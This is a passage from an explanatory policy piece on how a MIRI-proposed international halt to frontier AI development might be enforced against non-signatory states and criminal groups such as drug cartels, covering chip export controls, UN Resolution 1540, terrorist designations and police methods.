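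The United States claims control over many foreign-made chips that depend on American technology, and the November rule kept that claim. This gives it some power over countries that stay out of an agreement. A country without its own chip industry might join to keep its supply, much as states without nuclear weapons accepted inspections partly in return for civilian nuclear technology. Control over chip supply would do nothing about models that the country had already downloaded or stolen.

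MIRI proposes backing the demand for monitoring with the same threat of force that parties to the agreement would face, even at the risk of retaliation. A small country with one large data centre would probably take that threat seriously, but a nuclear power might not, because it would have reason to doubt that anyone would risk nuclear war over a copy they had not located.

The Security Council could extend some duties to states that had not signed a treaty. Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, requires every UN member to outlaw attempts by non-state groups to obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and to control exports of related materials. It does not mention AI models. A similar resolution on dangerous model weights could oblige governments to police their own territory, if none of the five permanent members vetoed it.

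### Criminal and terrorist groups

Police can search a private group's buildings, seize its computers and arrest its members, powers that governments lack over one another. Hacking and trade-secret laws may apply if the group stole a closed model. A group that simply kept an open-weight model after a shutdown would commit an offence only if its country had passed a law against possessing it.

The reader who asked MIRI about a Latin American drug cartel argued that cartels are rich, hard to defeat and already interested in unusual weapons, and that if everyone else stopped, building superintelligence would look to them like a way to win outright. The reader also doubted that a treaty could include cartels, since other countries would first have to recognise them as something like states. MIRI's researcher agreed that the problem was not trivial but compared it to keeping weapons of mass destruction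 from similar groups. The researcher expected governments to crack down on chip smuggling and try to stop researchers from joining cartels, as they do with terrorist recruits, and expected social pressure to deter many researchers.

A large cartel could plausibly raise the roughly $310 million that 10,000 H100s would cost at 2025 prices. Hiding the site's power supply and cooling plant, and finding people who knew how to train a frontier model, would be harder. Mexican cartels have reportedly kidnapped telecommunications engineers to build private radio networks, so social pressure may be less effective than the researcher hopes. Still, forcing a captive to maintain a known piece of equipment is easier than forcing a team to do original research.

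In February 2025 the United States designated several cartels, including the Sinaloa cartel, as foreign terrorist organisations. Knowingly supplying them with equipment, training or expert advice is therefore a serious federal crime, which would include supplying chips or helping them run a model.

A cartel that wanted only to use a finished model for hacking or fraud would be harder to stop, because it would need far fewer chips and helpers. Police would have to rely on informants, seized phones and the group's mistakes. Such methods have worked when criminals depended on outside technology. In 2021 the FBI revealed that it had been secretly running Anom, an encrypted phone service popular with organised crime, and police in several countries arrested more than 800 people. A group that ran a downloaded model on its own machines would need no such service, so police would have fewer chances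 to listen in.
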